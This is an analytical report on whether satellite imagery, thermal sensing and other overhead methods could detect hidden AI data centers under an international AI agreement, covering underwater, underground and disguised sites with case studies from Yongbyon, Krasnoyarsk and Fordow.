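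The Singaporean company Keppel began building a 25 MW floating data center in early 2026 that is meant to use seawater for cooling, according to w.media's *Singapore’s floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026). It would need only about 0.6 m³ of water a second, but the vessel itself will be visible from above.

### When a warm plume shows at the surface

A thermal image of water shows the temperature of a surface layer much less than a millimeter thick, because water strongly absorbs infrared radiation. Heat deeper in the water is detectable only if it warms that layer.

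Warm water is lighter than cold water, so a discharge at the surface tends to spread out in a thin layer. Water from a deep pipe mixes with colder water as it rises. Many coastal plants end their outfall pipes with a diffuser, a row of small openings that speeds up the mixing. If one cubic meter of discharge that is 10 °C warmer than the sea mixes with 49 cubic meters of seawater, the mixture is 0.2 °C warmer than the sea.

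The surface also loses heat to the air. In a moderate wind, water loses very roughly 40 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius above its normal temperature. A steady 200 MW could therefore keep at most about 5 km² of water 1 °C warmer than usual, even if none of the heat mixed downward. The same 200 MW would warm a 1 km² lake with little flow through it by about 5 °C, which an analyst could probably detect by comparing the lake with others nearby.

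The sea dilutes waste heat more than a river or lake does. Start Campus' *Relatório de Conformidade Ambiental do Projeto de Execução* (2024) describes how the company will check the sea temperature at Sines. Portuguese law limits the average rise over a month to 3 °C at 30 meters from the outfall. The company expects a rise there of about 0.5 to 1 °C, the same size as the sea's natural variation over a day. If that is right, even 590 MW of heat could be hard to identify at that distance. But the prediction comes from a computer model. The legal test also averages temperature over the full depth, so the surface could be warmer than the average.

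Other industrial discharges nearby can make a data center's heat harder to identify. A planned hydrogen plant would use the same discharge channels as the Start Campus data center, and Start Campus says the two discharges would be indistinguishable once the plant was running. ABL's *Advanced Hydrodynamic modelling for Seawater Cooling at Start Campus Data Centre* also had to account for cold water from a nearby gas terminal, which mixes with the warm discharge. An undeclared data center could make its heat harder to detect by sharing an outfall with a power station. A large nuclear reactor sheds about 2,000 MW of heat, so another 200 MW would raise the heat in the discharge by only a tenth.

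Tides move a plume from one side of an outfall to the other, and on shallow coasts, mudflats warmed by the sun can look like a discharge. Images from before a plant opened help separate its heat from these effects. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Analysis on temperature field in the coastal area*, compared Landsat images of a Chinese nuclear plant from before and after it started. They found large differences between seasons before the plant had released any heat. Someone searching for an undeclared site wouldn't know which images were taken before it opened.

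### The 100 km plume at Younggwang

A large enough discharge is easy to see despite these difficulties. In *Application of satellite infrared data for mapping of thermal plume contamination*, Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues (2006) used thermal images from 1985 to 2003 to study warm water from the 5,900 MW Younggwang nuclear plant on South Korea's west coast. Coarse images from US weather satellites showed how far the plume extended, while Landsat images showed its shape and direction (Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2003). The researchers could follow the warm water for up to 100 km.

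The published figure of 5,900 MW is the Younggwang nuclear plant's electrical output. Nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so at full power Younggwang releases roughly 12,000 MW of heat into the sea. That is 60 times as much as a 200 MW data center releases; using the electrical output would give a ratio of only 30.

By the estimate above, 12,000 MW could keep up to 300 km² of sea 1 °C warmer, for example a strip 100 km long and 3 km wide. For 200 MW, a strip of the same shape would be about 13 km long and 400 meters wide. That is four Landsat pixels across, so an analyst might notice it on a calm day. The real plume would probably be much shorter, because a narrow plume mixes with the surrounding water faster than a wide one.

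### Cooling water at Yongbyon

The Yongbyon nuclear complex in North Korea is a better comparison for a data center. Its older reactor, called the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, releases roughly 20 to 25 MW of heat, about as much as a data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents. North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008 during disarmament talks. It later restarted the reactor using water from the Kuryong River for cooling, so analysts began monitoring the river instead of looking for vapor above the tower.

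Ordinary images often show the outflow. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (August 2021), by 38 North, a group that analyzes North Korea, reported water entering the river through a new channel. The group took this as evidence that the reactor had probably restarted, although the generator building was not emitting steam, which it had done in earlier periods of operation. But pumps can also produce an outflow by moving cold water through a reactor that is off.

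Thermal images can settle that question. *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021), by Beyond Parallel, a project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used three images from that autumn. River temperatures varied by up to 4 °C, and the warmest water was near the mouth of the discharge channel. The clearest image was taken at about 10:30 at night, when the land had cooled. The following winter, Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* found a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river. Ordinary photographs can also show melted ice, so they can partly replace thermal images in freezing weather.

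The most systematic test is Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, which compared 29 sets of Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other reports of when Yongbyon's reactors were running. The images showed strong heat in eight months of operation, weak heat in seven others, and no distinguishable heat in at least one, so Landsat gave a clear signal only about half the time. Much of that signal came from the reactor buildings. Beyond Parallel also describes warm water downstream in two of the months with strong heat, both Decembers.

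There were no false positives (strong heat while a reactor was off), and Beyond Parallel concludes that strong heat is good evidence of operation. However, it describes only three interruptions, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The river did show one confounding signal in January 2022, a warm spot just south of the reactors that was probably shallow rock and sand heated by the sun.

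Independent confirmation is also scarce. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) last recorded water flowing from the complex's newer, 100 MW reactor on August 8, 2025, before a three-month break. The International Atomic Energy Agency said the reactor had probably shut down in early August. The two accounts agree, but the agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and itself relies heavily on satellite images.

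Sharper thermal images help show which reactor is running. Landsat couldn't separate the two reactors' discharges, but SatVu's *Use case* describes an image from December 2023 with warm water at both outflow points. A few weeks earlier, haze had made the heat harder to distinguish.

North Korea has since covered the older reactor's building with insulating cladding, possibly just to keep heat in, according to Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor*. The cladding doesn't hide the outflow, and a high-resolution image still showed foam where the water entered the river. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports a Landsat image in which the reactor looked colder than the frozen river, though melted snow and ice along the bank suggested that the reactor was discharging warm water.

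The Yongbyon case is strong evidence that analysts can detect the waste heat of a 20 MW facility in a small river, at least in good conditions. The analysts had known the facility's location for decades and knew which bend of the river to examine, so the case does not show that they could have found it this way. The images also did not show how much power the reactors were producing.

### Computers on the seabed

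An owner could also put the computers themselves in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could use underwater data centers to evade a treaty limiting AI. An underwater data center is a set of sealed capsules, usually steel, with a cable to shore for power and data. Some designs pump seawater through heat exchangers behind the servers. Others submerge the servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, and the heat passes through the capsule's walls.

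Existing projects are tiny compared with AI data centers on land:

| Project | In the water | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Natick, phase 1, California | August to December 2015 | 11 m | One rack |
| Microsoft's Natick, phase 2, Orkney, Scotland | June 2018 to July 2020 | 36 m | 864 servers, 240 kW |
| Highlander, Hainan, China | Commercial use since 2023 | 35 m | Two modules of about 400 servers; power unclear |
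| Highlander, Shanghai, China | In operation since May 2026 | 10–35 m, not fully submerged | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned |

Microsoft ended Natick in 2024. Fewer than 1% of the servers in its second phase failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but nobody could repair or upgrade them without raising the capsule.

Teague and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that uses 150 to 200 MW, about 65 to 87 times the present load at Shanghai. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spaced 15 to 30 meters apart, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. To estimate the warming, they treat the sea as a stream that flows past the cluster and carries off all its heat:

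Temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current × width × mixing depth)

For the open coast, they ask how fast the current must be to keep the rise below 0.3 °C, which they take as the largest rise that natural variation would hide. They use 200 MW, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters:

200 MW ÷ (4.0 MJ/(m³·°C) × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Coastal currents are usually faster than this, so they conclude that thermal detection would usually fail. For calm water, they assume 150 MW of heat, a current of 0.005 meters per second and a width of 300 meters. The water warms by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixes through the full 35-meter depth, or 2.4 °C if it stays within a 10-meter layer in summer. A satellite might detect this warming, so a government trying to hide a cluster would have to avoid lakes and sheltered inlets, where construction would otherwise be easier.

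### How firm the estimates are

The result for the open coast depends strongly on the 0.3 °C threshold. Teague and colleagues take it from the natural variation of ocean basins, but an analyst would compare one patch of coast with the water beside it. The cluster also stays in place, so the analyst could average many images. If natural differences of 0.5 °C were random from one image to the next, averaging 25 images would reduce them to 0.1 °C. To keep the rise below 0.1 °C, the current would have to be at least 0.5 meters per second.

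Tides cause another problem for the owner because heat can build up when the current slows. Where the tidal current peaks at 0.5 meters per second, it is slower than 0.17 meters per second for about a fifth of the time. In an hour of still water, 200 MW from the most compact cluster could warm the 10 meters of water above it by about 1 °C. To observe this warming, a satellite would have to pass during that hour, under a clear sky.

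The assumptions about depth and width favor detection. In summer, a warm layer often floats on colder water. Water heated at 35 meters could still be colder than this layer and stop rising beneath it, so the surface might not warm at all. In winter, the heat could mix through the full 35 meters, and a current of only 0.05 meters per second would be enough to hide it. Hiding the heat from a 300-meter-wide cluster would take a current one-third as fast as for a 100-meter-wide one.

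A speed of 0.17 meters per second therefore does not reliably separate hidden discharges from visible ones. The broader conclusion still seems right. A deep cluster on an open coast would usually produce a faint, wide and shifting warm patch, if any. Yongbyon's outflow was easier to detect, even though it carried a tenth of the heat, because it entered a small river at one point on the surface.

The owner of a data center on land could get much the same concealment by running a long outfall pipe to a diffuser in deep water. The intake and the building would still be visible, but the computers would be far easier to repair.

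### Why sharper thermal images are not enough

Teague and colleagues argue that SatVu's HotSat satellites, despite their 3.5-meter pixels, are not suited to measuring the sea's true temperature, because that requires long-wave sensors with two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers.

The two channels correct for water vapor in the air, which absorbs some of the radiation from the sea and makes it look too cold. Vapor absorbs more at 12 micrometers than at 11, so the difference between the two readings shows how large the correction should be:

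Sea temperature ≈ T₁₁ + a × (T₁₁ − T₁₂) + b

T₁₁ and T₁₂ are the brightness temperatures in the two channels, and a and b are constants that researchers set by comparing satellite readings with measurements at sea. Suppose the sea is at 20 °C and humid air lowers T₁₁ to 18 °C and T₁₂ to 17 °C. If a is 2 and b is 0, the formula gives 18 + 2 × (18 − 17) = 20 °C.

HotSat's main handicap is that it records only one broad mid-wave band, so it can't make this correction. By day, sunlight reflected from waves adds another error. MODIS, the NASA instrument behind the heat-island study, can measure sea temperature at night because it has two narrow mid-wave channels near 4 micrometers.

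An analyst can find an outfall without knowing the water's true temperature. At Yongbyon, SatVu needed only to show that the water near the pipes was warmer than the river around it. Small pixels help greatly when a plume is narrow and has a clear edge. A seabed cluster might warm a patch hundreds of meters wide by only a few tenths of a degree, with no clear edge, and uneven humidity could produce a similar pattern. An analyst would look for such a small change by comparing different nights, but SatVu's relative temperature scale makes that hard.

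The instruments that measure sea temperature well have large pixels, typically 750 meters to 1 km wide. A 9-hectare patch of water 2.4 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the reading of a 1 km pixel by only about 0.2 °C. About nine of Landsat's 100-meter pixels would cover the same patch, which might be enough to detect it in calm water.

### Construction and repairs

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater cluster is much easier to notice during construction or maintenance than from its heat. Once it is in place at 35 meters, ordinary and radar images don't show it either. But installing it requires building dozens of capsules, carrying them to sea and laying a power cable. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar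 satellites can help find one that has stopped broadcasting.

Shipyards may be a weaker clue, because many more yards could probably make a capsule than can build a full-sized submarine. Teague and colleagues point out that only about 14 to 17 countries can build such submarines, but the water pressure at 35 meters is only about 3.5 atmospheres above that at the surface, far less than a military submarine has to withstand. Another proposed design fills the capsule with liquid at the same pressure as the sea, so its walls could be much thinner.

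Repairs would be the owner's biggest problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Software can work around many faults, but some require a technician to clean or reconnect an optical cable. The owner would have to install many spares or keep sending ships to the same place, where satellites could photograph them.

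No one has tested this argument on a real attempt at concealment. It also depends on someone watching at the right time. A government could lay the cable before a treaty took effect, or present it as part of an offshore wind farm. Even so, Teague and colleagues think a government hiding a large cluster would probably prefer an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries attract less attention and technicians can walk to the racks.

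## Underground sites and disguised buildings

On land, an owner can hide a data center by putting it underground or by making it look like something else. Rock conceals the building and the computers, but the heat still has to come out. A data center disguised as another kind of industrial building stays visible, so the disguise works only if observers misjudge the building's purpose.

### Why rock can't store the heat

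A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents sheds about 10 MW of heat, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴ joules a year. A cubic meter of granite absorbs about 2.2 MJ for each degree it warms. If the rock can warm by 20 °C, storing a year's heat takes:

3.2 × 10¹⁴ J ÷ (2.2 × 10⁶ J/(m³·°C) × 20 °C) ≈ 7 million m³

That is a cube about 190 meters wide, and most mountains are much bigger. The difficulty is that heat moves through rock very slowly. In a time t it penetrates a distance of roughly:

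d = √(α × t)

Here α is the rock's thermal diffusivity, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m² per second for granite. After a year, d is about 6 meters, so only a thin layer of rock around each tunnel can absorb heat. At that thickness, 7 million m³ of rock would cover about 1.2 km² of tunnel wall.

A tunnel 10 meters wide and 8 meters high has 36 m² of walls, floor and ceiling per meter of length. Absorbing the heat would take more than 30 km of this tunnel, while the computers would fit into about 200 meters.

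The rock would also keep getting hotter. Under a steady supply of heat, the wall's temperature rise is proportional to the square root of time, so a wall that warmed by 20 °C in the first year would have warmed by 40 °C after four years. Groundwater can carry some heat away through cracks, but the water then comes out at a spring, a river or the sea.

The heat therefore has to leave in air or water. These are rough sizes for 10 MW, with air moving at 10 meters per second and water at 2:

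| How the heat leaves | Flow | Size of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Dry air, warmed by 10 °C | 830 m³/s | Shaft about 10 m wide |
| Damp air from a cooling tower underground | 170 m³/s | Shaft about 5 m wide |
| Water, warmed by 10 °C | 0.24 m³/s | Pipe about 40 cm wide |

An air-cooled site also needs intakes of about the same total size. In an image with 30 cm pixels, a shaft 10 meters wide spans more than 30 pixels. The same shaft fills about seven pixels in a HotSat thermal image, but it would raise the temperature reading of a Landsat pixel by only about 0.1 °C. A water-cooled site may need no large shaft, so rivers and coasts are harder to search.

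Heat from a tunnel 50 meters down takes on the order of 70 years to reach the surface, so thermal images can show only the tunnel's openings. But a room under 5 meters of rock could warm the ground above it within a year, and might melt snow there.

### What an observer can look for

Happer, Cornwall and colleagues wrote the best public study of the problem, *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (1999), for the Pentagon's research agency. They were members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They found that no single method was enough, and noted that nearly every earlier report had also concluded there were "no silver bullets". But they considered satellite and aircraft images promising, especially comparisons of images from different dates.

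| Trace | What shows from above | Why it may mislead or be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Excavated rock | A growing pile, or trucks carrying rock away | Mines and road tunnels produce it too, and an old mine may need no new digging |
| Entrances | A tunnel mouth with a road or railway | Storage sites and military shelters look similar |
| Air shafts | Openings, fans and sometimes vapor | Mines and road tunnels also need ventilation |
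| Power supply | A line or substation serving no visible customer | A nearby factory or town can account for it |
| Traffic | Vehicles, parking and housing | A finished data center needs few staff |
| Melted snow | Bare ground around vents, buried pipes or shallow rooms | Only in winter, and ordinary heating pipes also melt snow |

Excavating a hall with 2,000 m² of floor and a height of 8 meters removes 16,000 m³ of solid rock. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so a pile 5 meters high would cover about 5,000 m², or 50 Sentinel-2 pixels. Access tunnels could easily double that area. A hall for 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave a pile covering about 5 hectares, which is hard to miss in an area with no mining.

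Digging can also make the ground sink. Happer and colleagues describe a British tunnel 4.25 meters wide and 13.4 meters deep in clay. The surface above it sank 2.2 cm in 23 days and 8 cm in 504 days. Radar satellites can measure such movements by comparing two images of the same place for changes in the phase of the returning waves (the point each wave has reached in its cycle). For the satellite Happer and colleagues use as an example, a change of one full cycle corresponds to 28 mm of movement toward or away from it.

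Sentinel-1 now provides suitable images for free, so an analyst can look for sinking that began years ago. But the method works best for shallow tunnels in soft ground. A well-built hall in hard rock 100 meters down may not move the surface enough to measure.

Low-flying aircraft can also carry magnetic and gravity sensors. A briefing to the JASON group described magnetic sensors that could detect power lines up to 100 meters underground. These sensors detect the field from unbalanced currents, so a well-balanced cable is harder to find. The group also calculated that a sensor measuring small changes in gravity could detect a tunnel 10 meters wide at a depth of 45 meters from 100 meters above the ground, but it called the prospects for this method uncertain. A government hiding a site is also unlikely to permit the flights.

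Hot exhaust air also makes the scene behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that someone on the ground could easily see this from 3 km away, against a background several kilometers behind the vent. Seen from above, the background is the ground, only a few meters below the hot air. By their estimate of how far the light bends, ground 5 meters below would appear to shift by 5 mm, far too little for a satellite to detect. The real shift would be smaller, because they assumed air bends light about three times as much as it does.

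Tunnel hunting in Korea has had discouraging results. Between 1974 and 1990, hundreds of South Korean and American personnel found four North Korean tunnels under the border, although defectors indicated that about a dozen existed by the end of the 1970s. The searchers had aerial photographs, drilling rigs and access to the ground on their side of the border. Happer and colleagues attribute the finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck.

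A large data center should be easier to find than those tunnels, which did not need a large power supply or cooling. The Korean case is a better guide to how hard it is to find an empty tunnel, or one whose computers are switched off.

### Data centers in mines and tunnels

The Lefdal data center in western Norway occupies a former olivine mine with about 120,000 m² of floor space. Cold water from the deep fjord beside it removes the heat, so it has little need for outdoor fans. The features outside are mainly the mine entrance and its road, the electricity supply, and the seawater intake and discharge. Any of these could also belong to a working mine or a small port.

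Lefdal is close to ideal for concealment, although its owner advertises it. Miners had removed the rock years before the computers arrived, so images from before and after the conversion would show little digging. The fjord can also absorb far more heat than the site produces. The most useful change to look for would be in the power supply, because a data center may need much more electricity than the mine did.

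Tencent, a Chinese internet company, has built a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province and cools it largely with outdoor air. By the estimate above, dry air must flow at about 830 m³ per second to carry away each 10 MW of heat, so the hill needs large openings even if the rock hides the servers. The site is not secret, and a photograph in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) shows it on its hillside. An owner may choose to build inside rock to protect a data center from storms or attack.

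Both companies publicize their sites, so neither case shows how well an owner could hide one. The nuclear sites below are better evidence, because their governments tried to keep them secret.

### The reactors near Krasnoyarsk

In 1950 the Soviet Union began building a plutonium plant inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River, downstream of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. NTI's *Mining and Chemical Combine (GKhK)* lists three reactors and a plant for separating the plutonium, all underground. According to *C.I.S.'s Nuclear Facilities*, the complex lies 200 to 250 meters below the surface. American analysts called it Dodonovo, after a nearby village.

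Declassified documents show how they learned about it:

| Date | Source | What the analysts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1951 | A defector | Many trainloads of mining equipment had gone there in 1950; he thought it was a uranium mine |
| By 1952 | An official Soviet directory | The administrative centers near the site had disappeared from the list |
| By 1957 | A German prisoner of war who had worked on the site | He had heard of many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels |
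| Early 1957 | Photographs from a camera balloon | A new city, laboratories, machine shops and what looked like a vast mine |
| August 1957 | A U-2 spy plane | Nothing, because of cloud |
| 1957 | A person who had been at the plant | The plant was entirely underground, and intense heat rose from an elevator shaft |
| 1970 | Photographs from above | Power lines and steam pipes led to the underground area |

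Most of the entries up to August 1957 come from *Mission to Birch Woods* by Lowenhaupt, the CIA analyst who also described the power estimates for the Urals. People supplied the first leads and the first mention of tunnels. The balloon photographs then confirmed that something very large was under construction, but they could not show what it was for. Lowenhaupt still called the installation only "possibly underground" when describing the photographs.

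The account of the heat comes from a CIA report published in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018). The source described workers sweating heavily and said some people were convinced that the plant was an atomic installation. The plant did not begin producing plutonium until 1958, so the heat probably came from machinery or heating pipes rather than a reactor. It is still a useful example of heat that people inside a site could easily notice but an overhead camera could not.

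A surface site shows how much the mountain hid. The same series of U-2 flights photographed the nuclear complex near Tomsk in clear weather on August 21, 1957. Analysts could identify uranium enrichment buildings, reactors, an unfinished plant for separating plutonium and a power station of about 400 MW. They had needed other intelligence to find the place, including a tailor's account of where 12,000 prisoners had gone to work and traces of enriched uranium on a fur hat. Once they had clear photographs, though, they could work out what most of the buildings did. (They mistook the state of the reactors, one of which was already running.)

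The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) maps a residential and industrial strip about 16 km long at Krasnoyarsk. The center's analysts traced two 35 kV power lines to the underground area, and steam pipes from the heating plants to tunnel entrances. Even with good photographs, and after watching the railcars that came and went, they still could not determine what one group of above-ground factory buildings made.

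Cooling water would have been the most direct sign that the reactors were running. JPRS (1992), a US government translation service, carried a report by the news agency TASS that two of the underground reactors had discharged radioactive cooling water into the Yenisei for 30 years. The river's flow there averages roughly 3,000 m³ a second. If the two reactors together released 4,000 MW of heat, they would have warmed the river by only about 0.3 °C once the water had fully mixed.

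A cooling tower can be much more revealing. In a report on another Soviet site, the CIA took vapor from a cooling tower as evidence that a research reactor was running, although it estimated that the reactor produced only 50 MW of heat.

Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, warned that steam from cooling towers would reveal the first plutonium plant. He recommended moving the plant to Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, which could cool it without towers. The lake might help enemy pilots navigate, but he thought this mattered little because the area had many lakes of similar shape. The move avoided the steam but put the heat into the lake, where a Landsat image from before 1989 shows a plume of warm water.

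An underground data center would probably be harder to notice than the Krasnoyarsk plant was. More than 27,000 prisoners were working at Krasnoyarsk in 1953, and the plant needed a new city for its workers. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a much smaller hall and perhaps a few dozen staff. But analysts in 1957 had to rely on drifting balloons and occasional flights, while today's satellites can photograph the same valley every few days.

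### Fordow

Iran built the Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the plant on September 21, 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years and that, early in construction, it could have had several uses.

The agency reported in November 2009 that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said that it had begun building the enrichment plant there only in the second half of 2007, having previously set the site aside for protection against attack. The images show that work began earlier, but not what the first tunnels were for. Inspectors who entered in October 2009 confirmed that the halls were for enrichment and that Iran had not yet installed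 any centrifuges.

So images alone could show that Iran was digging and when. The public record doesn't show which secret sources identified the purpose of the digging, but the officials' remarks suggest that images of the mountain were not enough to identify it.

Even a facility deep in a mountain needs openings for air. After American bombers attacked Fordow in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the bombs had entered through two ventilation shafts. He described an officer who had studied the site since 2009, including the excavated rock, the shafts and the electrical systems.

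Fordow was easier to hide than a large data center. Its design called for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each one drew 300 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the plant would need less than 1 MW. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would give off at least 100 times as much heat and need far more air or water to remove it.

### Computing that looks like industry

A factory or a cryptocurrency mine can also have a large power line, rows of fans and heat output at all hours, so an owner could disguise a data center as one of these. The equipment would still be visible, and an observer could check whether the rest of the site fits the disguise.

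| Apparent use | What resembles a data center | What usually differs |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | Very large, steady power supply | Very long buildings with vents along the roof, raw material silos, pollution scrubbers, shipments of metal |
| Chemical plant | Cooling towers, substation, work at all hours | Columns, tanks, pipes between buildings, tanker traffic |
| Chip factory | Chillers, cooling towers, generators, substation | Gas tanks, exhaust scrubbers, wastewater treatment |
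| Cold store | Roof fans that run all night | Many loading docks and steady truck traffic |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Nearly all its electricity becomes heat | Often cheaper buildings, simple air cooling and few backup generators |

Smelters are the easiest of these to check because their output is heavy. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that uses 500 MW makes roughly 860 tonnes a day. It also takes in about 1,600 tonnes a day of alumina, the powder it turns into aluminum. An analyst could look for the ships, trains or trucks that carry the alumina in and the metal out. A site with a smelter's power supply but almost no freight would be suspicious.

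A smelter also releases heat differently from a data center. Roughly half of its electricity ends up as chemical energy in the metal, and much of the rest escapes as hot air through the roofs, so the site has no obvious need for rows of chillers.

A small data center inside a real smelter would be much harder to notice. Diverting 10 MW from the smelter's 500 MW supply would reduce output by about 17 tonnes a day, less than one truckload. No estimate from overhead images is accurate enough to detect a 2% discrepancy between a factory's power and its output. The cooling equipment would still be visible, but it might look like part of the smelter. The owner would need a working factory, or the cooperation of someone who has one, and more people would know about the computers.

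Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers because they are also full of computers. A mine can stop work when electricity is expensive, so it has little reason to pay for backup generators. New generators at a mine may mean the owner is converting it for AI, but their absence proves little because some AI sites also have little backup power. Repeated thermal images could also help tell the two apart, because a mine that shuts down when power is expensive would sometimes look cold.

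An AI cluster can also sit inside an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that over 80% of data centers' power at the time went to work other than AI. Images might confirm that such a building was a data center without showing that it held AI chips. Liquid cooling could be a clue, but they expect that a government could hide the difference fairly easily, though they do not test this.

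A data center's architecture can mislead observers even when the owner isn't trying to hide it. Huawei's largest data center, also in Guizhou, looks like a European town, with a clock tower and a bridge with several arches. The Straits Times reports that a low, permanent hum hints at its real use, but satellites can't detect the sound. Software trained to look for large, flat roofs might miss the site.

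### Which kind of concealment is most likely?

Teague and colleagues rank an ordinary industrial building as the easiest option for a government hiding a large cluster, followed by an underground site and then an underwater one. They acknowledge that sites on land may be easier to detect once built, but still rank the underwater site last because they think marine construction and repairs are so hard to hide.

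| Concealment | What it removes from view | What it leaves or adds | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial building | Nothing, but it obscures the purpose | Cooling, power supply, and a factory that may not make sense | Maintaining a believable business |
| Underground | The halls and much of the equipment | Rock, entrances, power supply, and air shafts or water pipes | Excavation time and a limited choice of sites |
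| Underwater | The computers and their cooling | Ships, a power cable and a connection on shore | Difficult repairs |

Their ranking is plausible, but they compare the options in only one paragraph. They analyze underwater sites in detail and do no similar calculations for the alternatives. The ranking could also depend on size. A 10 MW site can hide among many ordinary buildings, but a 200 MW site cooled by air would need so much equipment that few industries would be a plausible cover. At that size, a data center in an old mine beside a large river might be harder to recognize than one disguised as a factory.

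Cost alone would probably not rule out an underground site. Removing 32,000 m³ of rock for a 10 MW hall and its access tunnels would cost $16 million at an assumed $500 per cubic meter, while 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million at $25,000 each. Time may matter more, because the owner has to excavate before installing anything, and satellites keep passing over during the work.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment could defeat searches for sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult. They do not rank the hiding places, and they say their paper does not investigate active concealment enough. Neither 2026 paper tests its conclusions against a case in which a government tried to hide a data center, and no such case appears to be public.

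The owner might also use several smaller sites instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart consider splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers that train a single AI system together. Each would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could hide each site and would accept a 30% cost increase to do so.

Splitting the cluster makes each site easier to disguise, but it also requires 20 power connections, 20 sets of cooling equipment and more people who could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factories that make them, in addition to watching for new buildings. Manufacturers' records still include chips that are hidden underground.

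## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a state searches a rival's territory from above and finds no undeclared data center, the rival may have none, or the search may have missed one. The result should be more reassuring the more likely the search was to find a site that existed, and that likelihood drops steeply as sites get smaller.

### How detectability falls with size

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed three sizes of site, at first assuming that nobody was trying to hide them. They concluded that overhead searches can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, that sites of 1,000 are much harder to distinguish from other buildings, and that sites of 100 have nothing distinctive on the outside. Much of their evidence comes from a US government survey of commercial buildings:

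| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Data centers of this power or more worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Large cooling towers or chiller plant | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² have any cooling tower | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space, have central chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
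| 100 (0.1 MW) | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 |

At 10 MW, the argument rests on cost, because tall cooling towers that stand on the ground are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The owner of a small ordinary building therefore has no reason to buy them.

A search for a 1 MW data center would have to consider every building with central chillers. About 3% of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have them, or roughly 177,000 buildings. One analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need about 15 years. A search for a 0.1 MW data center would have to check 2.5 million buildings, and extra analysts wouldn't help, because a data center's air conditioners look like those on neighboring buildings.

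These statistics show how common the equipment is, but not how often an analyst would mistake a 1 MW data center for a hotel. The computers might need only 200 m² of floor, while 1 MW of cooling could serve an office of about 10,000 m². Chillers that size would look odd beside a shed, so an owner who wanted to hide the computers would do better to put them in a larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one direct test, of Clymer's classifier, which missed all four sites below 10 MW in its sample, though intelligence agencies may already do better.

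The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents amounts to a power threshold. At the efficiency forecast for Google's fifth building in Omaha, a site at the threshold would need only 2 MW, which is in the range where the classifier failed.

If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. About a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is ten times the largest size Koopmanschap and Barten consider, so it excludes very little.

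### The chance that remains

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden site exists. Let d be the probability that the search would find it if it did. An empty search can happen in two ways. The site exists and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or there is no site, with probability 1 − p. The chance that a site exists after an empty search is therefore:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

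If p is 20% and d is 90%, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%. If d is 30%, it is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or 15%, which is not much lower than the original 20%.

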